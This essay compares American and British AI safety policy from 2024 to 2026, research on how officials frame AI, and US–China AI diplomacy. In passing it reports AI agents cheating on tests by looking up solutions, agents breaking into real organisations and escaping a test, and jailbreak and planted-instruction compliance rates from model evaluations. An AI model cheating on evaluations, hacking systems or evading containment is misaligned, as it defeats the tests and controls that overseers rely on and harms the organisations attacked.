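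When Lutnick renamed the institute, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not autonomy or civil rights. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NSM-25 was still in force, so the centre formally had two sets of instructions for a year.

CAISI's published work mostly followed Lutnick's version. In September 2025 its researchers compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and political bias. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. These results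 can help anyone choosing a model, but they also help American companies sell theirs.

Loss of control appeared less often. Late in 2025 CAISI's researchers described agents that cheated on tests, for example by looking up solutions online. Their main concern was that cheating makes scores misleading, though an agent that ignores the purpose of a test is also a small example of a control problem. The centre's clearest work on loss of control is the guidance on "SI control incidents" that it helped write in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. CAISI hadn't published much about the subject under its old name either. Its joint tests with the British institute in late 2024 covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, but it never specialised in self-replication.

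### Biden's memorandum and Trump's

NSM-25 and the document that replaced it give the best direct comparison because both are presidential instructions to the national security agencies. Biden issued the first, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Trump signed the second, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026.

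| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the world in responsible use of AI and manage its risks | Gain a "decisive and enduring" advantage over all adversaries |
| Testing | Test commercial models for dangerous abilities; agencies assess the AI they use | Agencies test the AI they use |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list in a companion document | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance |
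| Suppliers | Make it easier for new companies to compete | Use several suppliers and drop those that repeatedly defy the policy |
| International aims | Build global norms and institutions | Share findings about foreign threats with allies |

Biden's and Trump's purposes are closer than their supporters might admit. Biden also warned that without "responsible speed" the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors, and wanted to preserve its lead in chips and computing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) correctly describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, but makes Biden sound more cautious than he was. The clearer difference is that Biden's officials wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", the central worry of the hazard frame. Trump's officials came closest to this in a definition of "AI incident response" that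 includes unintentional failures. They never used the term again in the published text, so it may be left over from a draft or belong to the classified annex.

Testing changed most. Biden had given the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The testers were to find out whether a model could help with hacking or weapons, carry out malicious behaviour by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The NSA was to run secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department was to do the same for their nuclear and radiological abilities. Agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year.

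NSPM-11 doesn't mention the institute under either name and isn't addressed to the Commerce Department. It requires intelligence and military officials to write standard methods for checking that AI systems are reliable, robust, "steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. An officer using a targeting system needs that, but a controllable model can still help a stranger make a nerve agent. The executive order that Trump had signed three days earlier includes some of the tests missing from NSPM-11, though its secret tests cover only hacking. Agencies may also have continued other tests without a presidential instruction.

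CDO Magazine's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Advance US’ Leadership in AI* (2024) reported that Biden's administration had barred agencies from using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, and had restricted its use in critical decisions on nuclear weapons and military action. The restrictions were in a framework published with the memorandum, NSM-25, and one required a person to remain involved in actions critical to the president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which seems to include the framework, and the published part of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It does prohibit censorship and unlawful surveillance and hold commanders responsible for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing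 Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses such assurances as "lip service". A ban on unlawful surveillance does add little, since the surveillance was already unlawful. But the agencies had 90 days to write new governance rules and a classified annex, which could have restored some of the detail.

Both presidents wanted several suppliers. Trump also required agencies to cancel, as far as the law allows, contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or altering military AI without approval, a rule that an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, relayed by Fudan University, connects to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The rule becomes awkward if a model misbehaves, because the developer may be the first to understand the fault but would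 need approval before disabling the model.

Biden made international governance one of his three main objectives and wrote that American success would depend partly on "effective global norms". Trump's only comparable instruction is for the State Department to share intelligence about foreign AI with allies. Biden also called recruiting skilled foreigners a national security priority and ordered faster visa processing. Trump relied on special pay and hiring powers, and his memorandum doesn't mention visas.

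Much of Biden's policy survived under Trump. Both presidents wanted secure computing centres, more technical staff, quicker purchasing, research on reliable AI, and government help for companies in protecting frontier models from foreign theft. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) puts this last aim near the top of its account of NSPM-11. The parts that disappeared mostly concerned the public, foreign governments and dangers that don't come from an adversary.

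### "Super intelligence" and the voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and letters. A week earlier he had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, refers to "limitless opportunities" and does not mention risk. The newspaper describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent opposed a new data centre in their community.

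The order defines "super intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. A program that predicts when a lorry's brakes will wear out can therefore count as super intelligence. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, including the kind they feared people couldn't control. An American diplomat who proposes limits on "super intelligence" will now have to explain whether they also cover ordinary programs like the one for brakes.

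Laws still say "artificial intelligence", because a president can't amend them by order. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The order has no immediate effect on testing, budgets or export rules, so it is the clearest case of a change in wording alone. The change may not be very successful, since a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) found that 53 percent of people preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

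The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed the same day, is almost the reverse. The terminology was new but much of the content came from the older debate on AI safety. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should detect hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent the model from breaking into other systems unintentionally.
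2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results.

The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign his accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that it imposes no penalties or legal duties, although the signatories left open the possibility of making its measures law later.

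Biden had obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, including outside testing before release, protection of model weights and ways to mark AI-generated content. Trump's accord is stricter about who inside a company must check the work, but its four layers don't cover marking content or researching bias. Crowell & Moring add that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise problems under competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

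Mint's *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* quotes Amodei as saying at the ceremony that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that the country could win safely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. That was consistent with his speech in Paris, but the administration was now asking companies to watch for models that break into computers by themselves, a danger he had shown little interest in then.

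### Why the change happened

The change of president best explains the American timing. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. A change of leadership doesn't explain the British timing. Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The same ministers who had made that promise renamed the institute seven months later, before introducing a bill.

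Chinese competition probably influenced the arguments for the shift more than its timing. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. This made warnings about a race sound more urgent in Paris. But Trump had already promised the repeal, and Biden's officials had written about strategic competitors in 2024 without giving up tests for autonomy or international norms. Rivalry with China is compatible with both policies, so it can't by itself explain the choice between them.

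Economic growth matters more in the British case. The government wanted data centres and investment, and had published a plan to attract them in January 2025. Growth explains why ministers started to talk about opportunities, but not why they put "security" in the institute's name, since the word has no obvious benefit for investors. Security was, however, popular in Washington and hard for anyone in Britain to oppose.

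The influence of industry pressure is hard to measure. The clearest sign of it is a change to the June 2026 order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access before release, while the final order asked for a month. Companies also lobbied over the Action Plan, but with different aims. Anthropic, for instance, asked for stronger government testing. Officials who already believed that regulation was harmful would have needed little persuading from companies that wanted less of it.

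New evidence of what AI could do explains little about the shift away from safety in early 2025, when better models gave officials reasons both to move faster and to be more careful, but it explains the partial return to safety in 2026 much better. Crowell & Moring says the June order seems to be a reaction to the hacking risks of frontier models, and the accord followed the disclosures about the agents' break-ins. The president, his party and his advisers' dislike of regulation were much the same as in 2025, so the incidents are the most plausible reason for the new requests.

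### Whether the two governments abandoned safety

Critics who think the governments abandoned safety have the strongest evidence on rights and fairness. Britain excluded bias from its institute's focus, to the dismay of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. American officials deleted related terms from their guidance and withdrew a detailed list of prohibited uses. They also gave up Biden's aim of building global rules.

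Defenders of the change say that both governments narrowed safety to dangers they could act on. This argument has some merit. A small institute can measure whether a model helps with hacking and pass the results to an agency that defends networks. "Safety" had also come to cover both offensive remarks by chatbots and human extinction, which need different experts, and an institute that tried to study every such risk might not have studied any of them well.

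The American and British governments seem to have kept working on the dangers that were severe enough to count as national security threats and dropped those that had become politically unwelcome. Their ability to act on a danger is a poor explanation for the choice. Governments have decades of experience with discrimination law and can order a benefits office to stop using a biased system immediately. They have far fewer tools against an AI agent that copies itself to other countries, yet Britain continued to pay for research on that danger.

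On this reading, Britain narrowed its institute's remit slightly and changed the research even less. The United States gave up more, in substance as well as in wording. From June 2025 CAISI's leaders no longer listed autonomy among its priorities, and a year later Trump withdrew the presidential instruction to test for it. Neither NSPM-11 nor the June 2026 order restored that task, even though autonomous behaviour was the problem in that summer's incidents. The accord leaves much of the checking to the companies that build the models and to auditors they hire.

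## What studies of AI strategies, speeches and news have measured

Researchers count frames in large collections of text to measure how often officials in general describe AI as an advantage, a weapon or a hazard, and whether their language has changed over the years. Comparing Biden's memorandum with Trump's can't show either. A few experiments also test whether a frame changes what people decide.

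### How researchers count frames

The texts that researchers choose limit what they can find. Defence strategies will mention adversaries more often than debates about schools do, whatever the government as a whole thinks.

Researchers then write a codebook, a set of instructions for recognising each frame. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) requires, among other criteria, that readers can easily distinguish a frame from other frames and that people other than the researcher can see it too. For *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (2023), Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann drafted categories from earlier research, and then all three read the same three texts, one each from the United States, China and the European Union. They compared their results, revised the categories and went through another three documents before coding the rest. Governments seldom named one another, so the researchers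 also had to judge from context when words such as "competitors" referred to a particular power.

Coding by hand is too slow for millions of articles. A computer can search them for a list of words, but a search for "arms race" also counts articles that deny there is one. Language models take more account of context, though their mistakes are harder to predict. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, had a model summarise sentences from European Parliament debates and suggest frames, such as AI's benefits or its impact on work. Experts then merged or discarded the suggestions. This method can find frames nobody thought to look for, but studies are easier to compare when their frames are chosen in advance.

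With any of these methods, researchers should check whether two readers would code the same passage the same way. For example, two coders could each sort the same 100 passages from defence speeches into the three frames.

| | Coder B: asset | Coder B: weapon | Coder B: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: asset | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder A: weapon | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: hazard | 0 | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 passages, but they would have agreed on some by luck. Each coder used "asset" for 50 passages, "weapon" for 30 and "hazard" for 20. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on a share of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

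κ = (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.42 / 0.62 ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, 0.68 counts as "substantial". This suggests that the coders applied shared rules, so a large difference, such as 50 asset passages against 20 hazard passages, probably doesn't depend on who did the coding. A small change, such as a rise in the weapon frame from 30 to 33 percent, could much more easily depend on it.

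The overall figure can also hide serious disagreement about particular frames. Here all 20 disagreements are between "weapon" and "hazard". The coders agree on 30 of the 50 passages that neither called "asset". Chance alone would give 26, so kappa for those passages is only 0.17. A reader could trust this study's count of the asset frame, but almost nothing it reported about the other two. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the codebook is right, since two coders can follow the same bad instruction.

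### News coverage from 2012 to 2020

The best-known counts of AI frames in the news come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, covers more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* from 2012 to 2019. It tracks a "competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between governments or companies. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised it.

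In a second brief, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from American sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used word lists to look for four frames and found at least one in 3,207 articles.

| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
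| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames. Killer Robots appeared in almost as large a share of AI articles in 2015, when campaigners for a ban were seeking attention, but by 2020 it was the rarest.

However, the word lists found none of the frames in more than 97 percent of the articles about AI. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of these articles and found six that did contain a frame. They considered this a small number, but if the same rate held for the rest, the lists missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as they found. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six errors. The totals are probably too low, but competition could still be the most common frame if the lists missed all four frames about equally often.

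The four frames also don't match the asset, weapon and hazard frames. Competition includes rivalry between companies, and its articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of the 1,702 competition articles, about 30 percent, so much of this coverage was companies describing their own markets. The list of terms for Killer Robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". An article about losing control of a civilian AI system could therefore count as one about weapons, which makes these figures unsuitable for comparing the weapon and hazard frames.

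### National strategies and security documents

Government strategies are written more carefully than most news articles, and they usually propose a remedy as well as describe a problem. In "Talking AI into Being" (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and highly disruptive, but they imagined different national futures with it. In 2021, Inga Ulnicane and colleagues studied 49 AI policy documents. Many of these blamed problems partly on the power of a few large companies and called for the state and society to take a more active role. The asset, weapon and hazard frames mostly leave out this concern.

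In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), 65 percent of the national strategies studied named international collaboration as an objective and 45 percent named national security. These figures add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of the strategies named both. Security was most prominent in the strategies of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. The percentages don't show which objective a government would prioritize if the two conflicted.

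Two studies looked more closely at security. Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis (2022) analysed American and Chinese military documents and concluded that "autonomous weapons" meant different things depending on national interests, which made shared rules harder to agree on. Jinghan Zeng (2021) argued that China's central government had presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local officials, companies, scholars and the public. He connected this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the leadership's concern for its own survival. Both studies interpret texts in depth and do not count frames, so they are better evidence of how the language works than of how common it is.

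Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied 30 codes to their 25 American texts and found "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, but 1.60 percent in Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. Differences this large probably don't depend on a few passages that were hard to code, although the researchers report no figure for agreement between coders.

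The difference could come from the institution's job or from the president in office, as in the dispute between Allison and Krasner. Most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term, but the researchers call that evidence inconclusive. The 25 texts come from officials, scientists and journalists, and too few are government documents to separate the institution's effect from the president's.

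Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of a longer study, use 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the EU to examine whether "arms race" fairly describes what governments write. The papers only occasionally describe AI as a weapon, which it would have to be in an arms race. A Chinese document mentions "killer bees", for example, and American texts discuss military abilities that AI would improve. More often, all three powers present AI as a key technology for the economy and society. They want status as well as wealth and security, and they see opportunities to cooperate, though PEASEC, Schmid and Reuter's research group, notes that they rarely take them.

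Schmid and colleagues prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", which fits the documents better than "arms race" because it allows for both competition and cooperation. They also warn that the older metaphor encourages escalation and puts speed ahead of safety. They may be right, but strategy papers can't establish this, because they show what governments wrote, not how the metaphor affected what they did.

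*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) is more recent and less reassuring. It reconstructs the stories that the same three powers tell in official documents, and concludes that these stories strengthen expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China, while the EU is more of a bystander that wants to lead on norms and standards. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their research questions, not from a split between rival camps of scholars, since Daniel Lambach worked on both. Schmid and colleagues asked whether the race is about weapons and found that it mostly isn't, while Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues asked whether the powers see one another as rivals. Both findings fit the asset frame, in which a country can compete fiercely over an ordinary industrial technology.

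### What parliaments discuss

The largest recent count, Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), covers speeches about AI and work rather than war. The researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 that might concern AI. They then used a language model to select the 5,317 that connected AI or automation to work, and to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. They did not give the model the speakers' party affiliations.

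The researchers checked the model against human readers. On 538 speeches, it agreed with the lead human coder about relevance 97.8 percent of the time (kappa 0.947). A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679, almost the same as in the invented example. For identifying frames, the model scored about 0.88 to 0.89 on the main set, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added frames. These scores are good enough for broad comparisons between parties, but most of the checking compared the model with a single person's reading.

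Speeches about AI rose from 1.06 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. Of the remedies that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were support for adoption and investment, 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent were training, and 2.3 percent were compensation for workers who lose out.

Parties differed mainly in how they described the problem. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis called AI a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of such speeches, and threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned both about equally. Workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet its politicians talked about AI much as mainstream conservatives did. Chueri and Törnberg think the radical right drew on its familiar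 themes of national strength and the danger of falling behind.

Members of governing parties were also more positive than members of opposition parties, even after controlling for party family, country and year. This is consistent with the idea that officials' jobs shape their opinions, though the study can't show that entering government changed anyone's mind.

The study counts competitiveness and modernisation as "opportunity", so its results suggest that the economic half of the asset frame is common well beyond defence ministries. They provide little evidence about the weapon and hazard frames, because "threat" means a threat to workers. A speech about military AI that didn't mention work would have been among the 14,094 candidates the researchers excluded.

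Two smaller studies come closer to the subject of security. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. One theme is "AI nationalism", in which senators and company representatives connect AI to American values and to rivalry with China. Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of the "American way of putting things in place", while the head of an AI company warned the Senate against copying China's regulations. Appeals to national identity can therefore support American rules or discourage rules that resemble China's. The study identifies themes but doesn't count how often senators used them.

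CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the European Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after the release of ChatGPT. Chueri and Törnberg showed that politicians elsewhere talked about AI more after 2023, but this does not necessarily mean that their ideas about it changed. Members of the European Parliament were working on the AI Act for most of this period, and legislators negotiating a law have good reason to keep describing the problem in the same way.

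### Whether frames change decisions

None of these counts shows that a frame affects a decision, because an official may choose a policy first and look for suitable words afterwards. To test the effect of wording, researchers have to vary it at random.

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published experiments about crime in an invented city. All participants saw the same crime figures, but some read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city and others that it was a "virus" infecting it. Around seven in ten of the "beast" group proposed more policing and punishment, compared with a little over half of the "virus" group, who were more likely to suggest social reform. When asked what had influenced them, most participants cited the figures and hardly any cited the metaphor.

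Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues reported four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the text without a metaphor, and found no difference between "beast" and "virus". Simply reading about crime made people favour enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and reported two new experiments in which the metaphors still had an effect. A single word can probably influence some readers under some conditions, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what a government will do once its officials start saying "arms race".

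The effect may also be smaller on officials than on the participants in these experiments, because officials know the subject, have colleagues who will object to a misleading comparison, and answer to a minister who may already have decided. But an official may also have spent ten years in an office built around one description of the problem, and an experiment that uses a short text can't test that kind of influence.

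For a study published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story and others expert information, and the messages also varied in whether they stressed ethics or competition. The clearest result was that stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, although AI is a technical subject.

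This is better evidence about politics than the crime experiments, because the legislators were doing their ordinary work. But the researchers measured engagement, such as whether a legislator clicked on a link, and a legislator can click out of curiosity and still vote with the party. The study supports the claim that presentation helps a subject get attention, which matters when a legislature has hundreds of other bills, but it does not show whether presentation changes the resulting law.

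### What officials say in private

Governments write public documents partly to influence the people who read them. Lambach and colleagues note that a government can use its account of AI to win support at home and to send signals to allies and adversaries. A strategy that promises cooperation may be sincere or may be meant to calm a rival, and researchers can't tell which by coding the text more carefully.

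Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat Biden's executive order as a cautious, regulatory text, and "risk" made up 42.24 percent of their codings of it. Amadori and colleagues quote writers who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials and who reported that every conversation "came back to China". According to these writers, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs but were determined to keep China from getting ahead. This account is second-hand, and officials talking to reporters also have an audience in mind. Still, the same administration limited China's access to advanced chips, which suggests that a count of words in the order alone would give a misleading picture of the administration's priorities.

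The frequency of a frame or word also does not measure its influence. Killer Robots was the rarest of the four news frames in 2020, though diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating over autonomous weapons for years. The commission's report mentions China 696 times, but a single sentence in an export rule can affect a chipmaker more than all those mentions.

Most of the texts are also old by the standards of AI. The CSET counts end in 2020, and the strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary date from 2017 to 2021. Even the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied end in April 2026, before the public learned that summer that AI agents had broken into real organisations. The European Parliament's steady language suggests that a new model doesn't always make older findings outdated. But the release of a popular chatbot is a different kind of event from an attack that nobody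 ordered, and these studies can't show whether the hazard frame became more common after the public learned of the attacks.

Anyone who repeats the counts will need to add "super intelligence" and "SI" to the word lists. Otherwise, a search of American documents would wrongly suggest that official interest dropped suddenly in late 2026.

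## How officials hold several frames at once

Some texts contain two or three frames. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to VOA, and added that "we have to watch it". He may not have noticed any tension between these statements. Other officials combine frames deliberately, in several ways.

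### Ways of combining frames

Officials often treat their own AI as an asset and a rival's as a weapon. The Biden administration did both in October 2024, when it issued a memorandum on AI and Treasury limited investment in Chinese AI companies. A program that sorts drone video could be a useful tool under the memorandum and a threat under Treasury's rule. This is consistent if the danger depends on who owns the program, as most people think it does with guns held by police and by burglars. This reasoning works badly for accidents, because a system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it.

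Some officials change frames depending on the audience. Late on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted "to stop our progress", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The announcement was partly for Beijing and the remarks were mostly for Americans, although both audiences could read both.

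A government can also divide the frames among its officials. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated with China about AI incidents, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". But Treasury, which led the talks on risk, also worked on the measures that annoyed Beijing most. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, it and the State Department helped draft the chip restrictions of November.

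Other officials put winning first and safety later. Jay Clayton, for example, argued that being first would help with the other risks. But it is hard to tell when the first stage is over. A leading country with a rival close behind will want a bigger lead before it negotiates, and the rival will be reluctant to accept terms that preserve that lead. The Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in the 1946 atomic energy talks.

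Finally, officials can choose words broad enough for every frame. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an Export-Import Bank conference, "Economic security is national security" (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). He wasn't talking about AI, but "security" could cover a subsidy for a chip factory, a ban on exporting a hacking tool and a warning about an AI agent that had escaped from a test.

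The Chinese government pairs "development" with "security". Its 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving the two equal weight, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of the same year repeats the formula. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. An official who uses it may mean making a system reliable, protecting it from hackers or keeping forbidden opinions from the public. The planning ministry can cite "development" when it funds data centres, and the internet regulator can cite "security" when it delays a chatbot's release, but the formula doesn't establish which of them should give way if they disagree.

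### The September agreement and its two versions

The American and Chinese governments used most of these methods in their 2026 diplomacy. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York about tariffs and related matters, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

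President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
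| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned in the list |

Apart from the name for AI, the commitments match almost word for word. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

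The two governments disagreed more seriously about what the agreement was for. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had concluded that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said fairness between them meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up".

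Wang's language fits the hazard frame, but it also serves a Chinese interest. American chip controls are a way of guarding against China, so a promise not to guard against each other would give China grounds to object to those controls. ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports that in the same briefing Wang complained that some Americans had stretched the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. He also said that AI couldn't develop safely without cooperation between the two countries, and he may well believe it.

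Trump, by contrast, had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but he still agreed to the channel. So an official can accept a policy that belongs to the hazard frame without adopting the frame, at least when the policy demands little of the official.

Nobody has said publicly what the channel is for in practice. Stan notes that the White House didn't say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

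Which warnings governments share would depend heavily on how they define a reportable incident. If an American laboratory's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would probably want to talk. But suppose the agent escaped from a test and the laboratory stopped it before it left the laboratory's network. Chinese laboratories could use a warning to check their own tests, but the warning would also reveal what the American model can do and how badly the laboratory had contained it. If governments had to report only threats to national security, Washington could decide that the escape didn't qualify.

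The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officers may need the crisis line more than the AI incident line to stop an unintended escalation.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the policy in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and hoped they could "reconcile the demands of competition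 with the responsibilities of leadership".

Exchanging test methods, for example, is a policy that fits several frames. Each side could learn how to detect a dangerous model without receiving the model itself. A test for whether an agent copies itself is fairly harmless to share, but a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to contain some of the knowledge it is meant to protect.

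The disputes over technology continued. In the spring Kratsios had accused Chinese entities, in a memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the memo among several hostile steps around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Six days after Bessent's speech, Washington added its ban on remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

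Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and a plan of action for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They announced no major breakthrough. On AI, the meeting mainly added the unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions.

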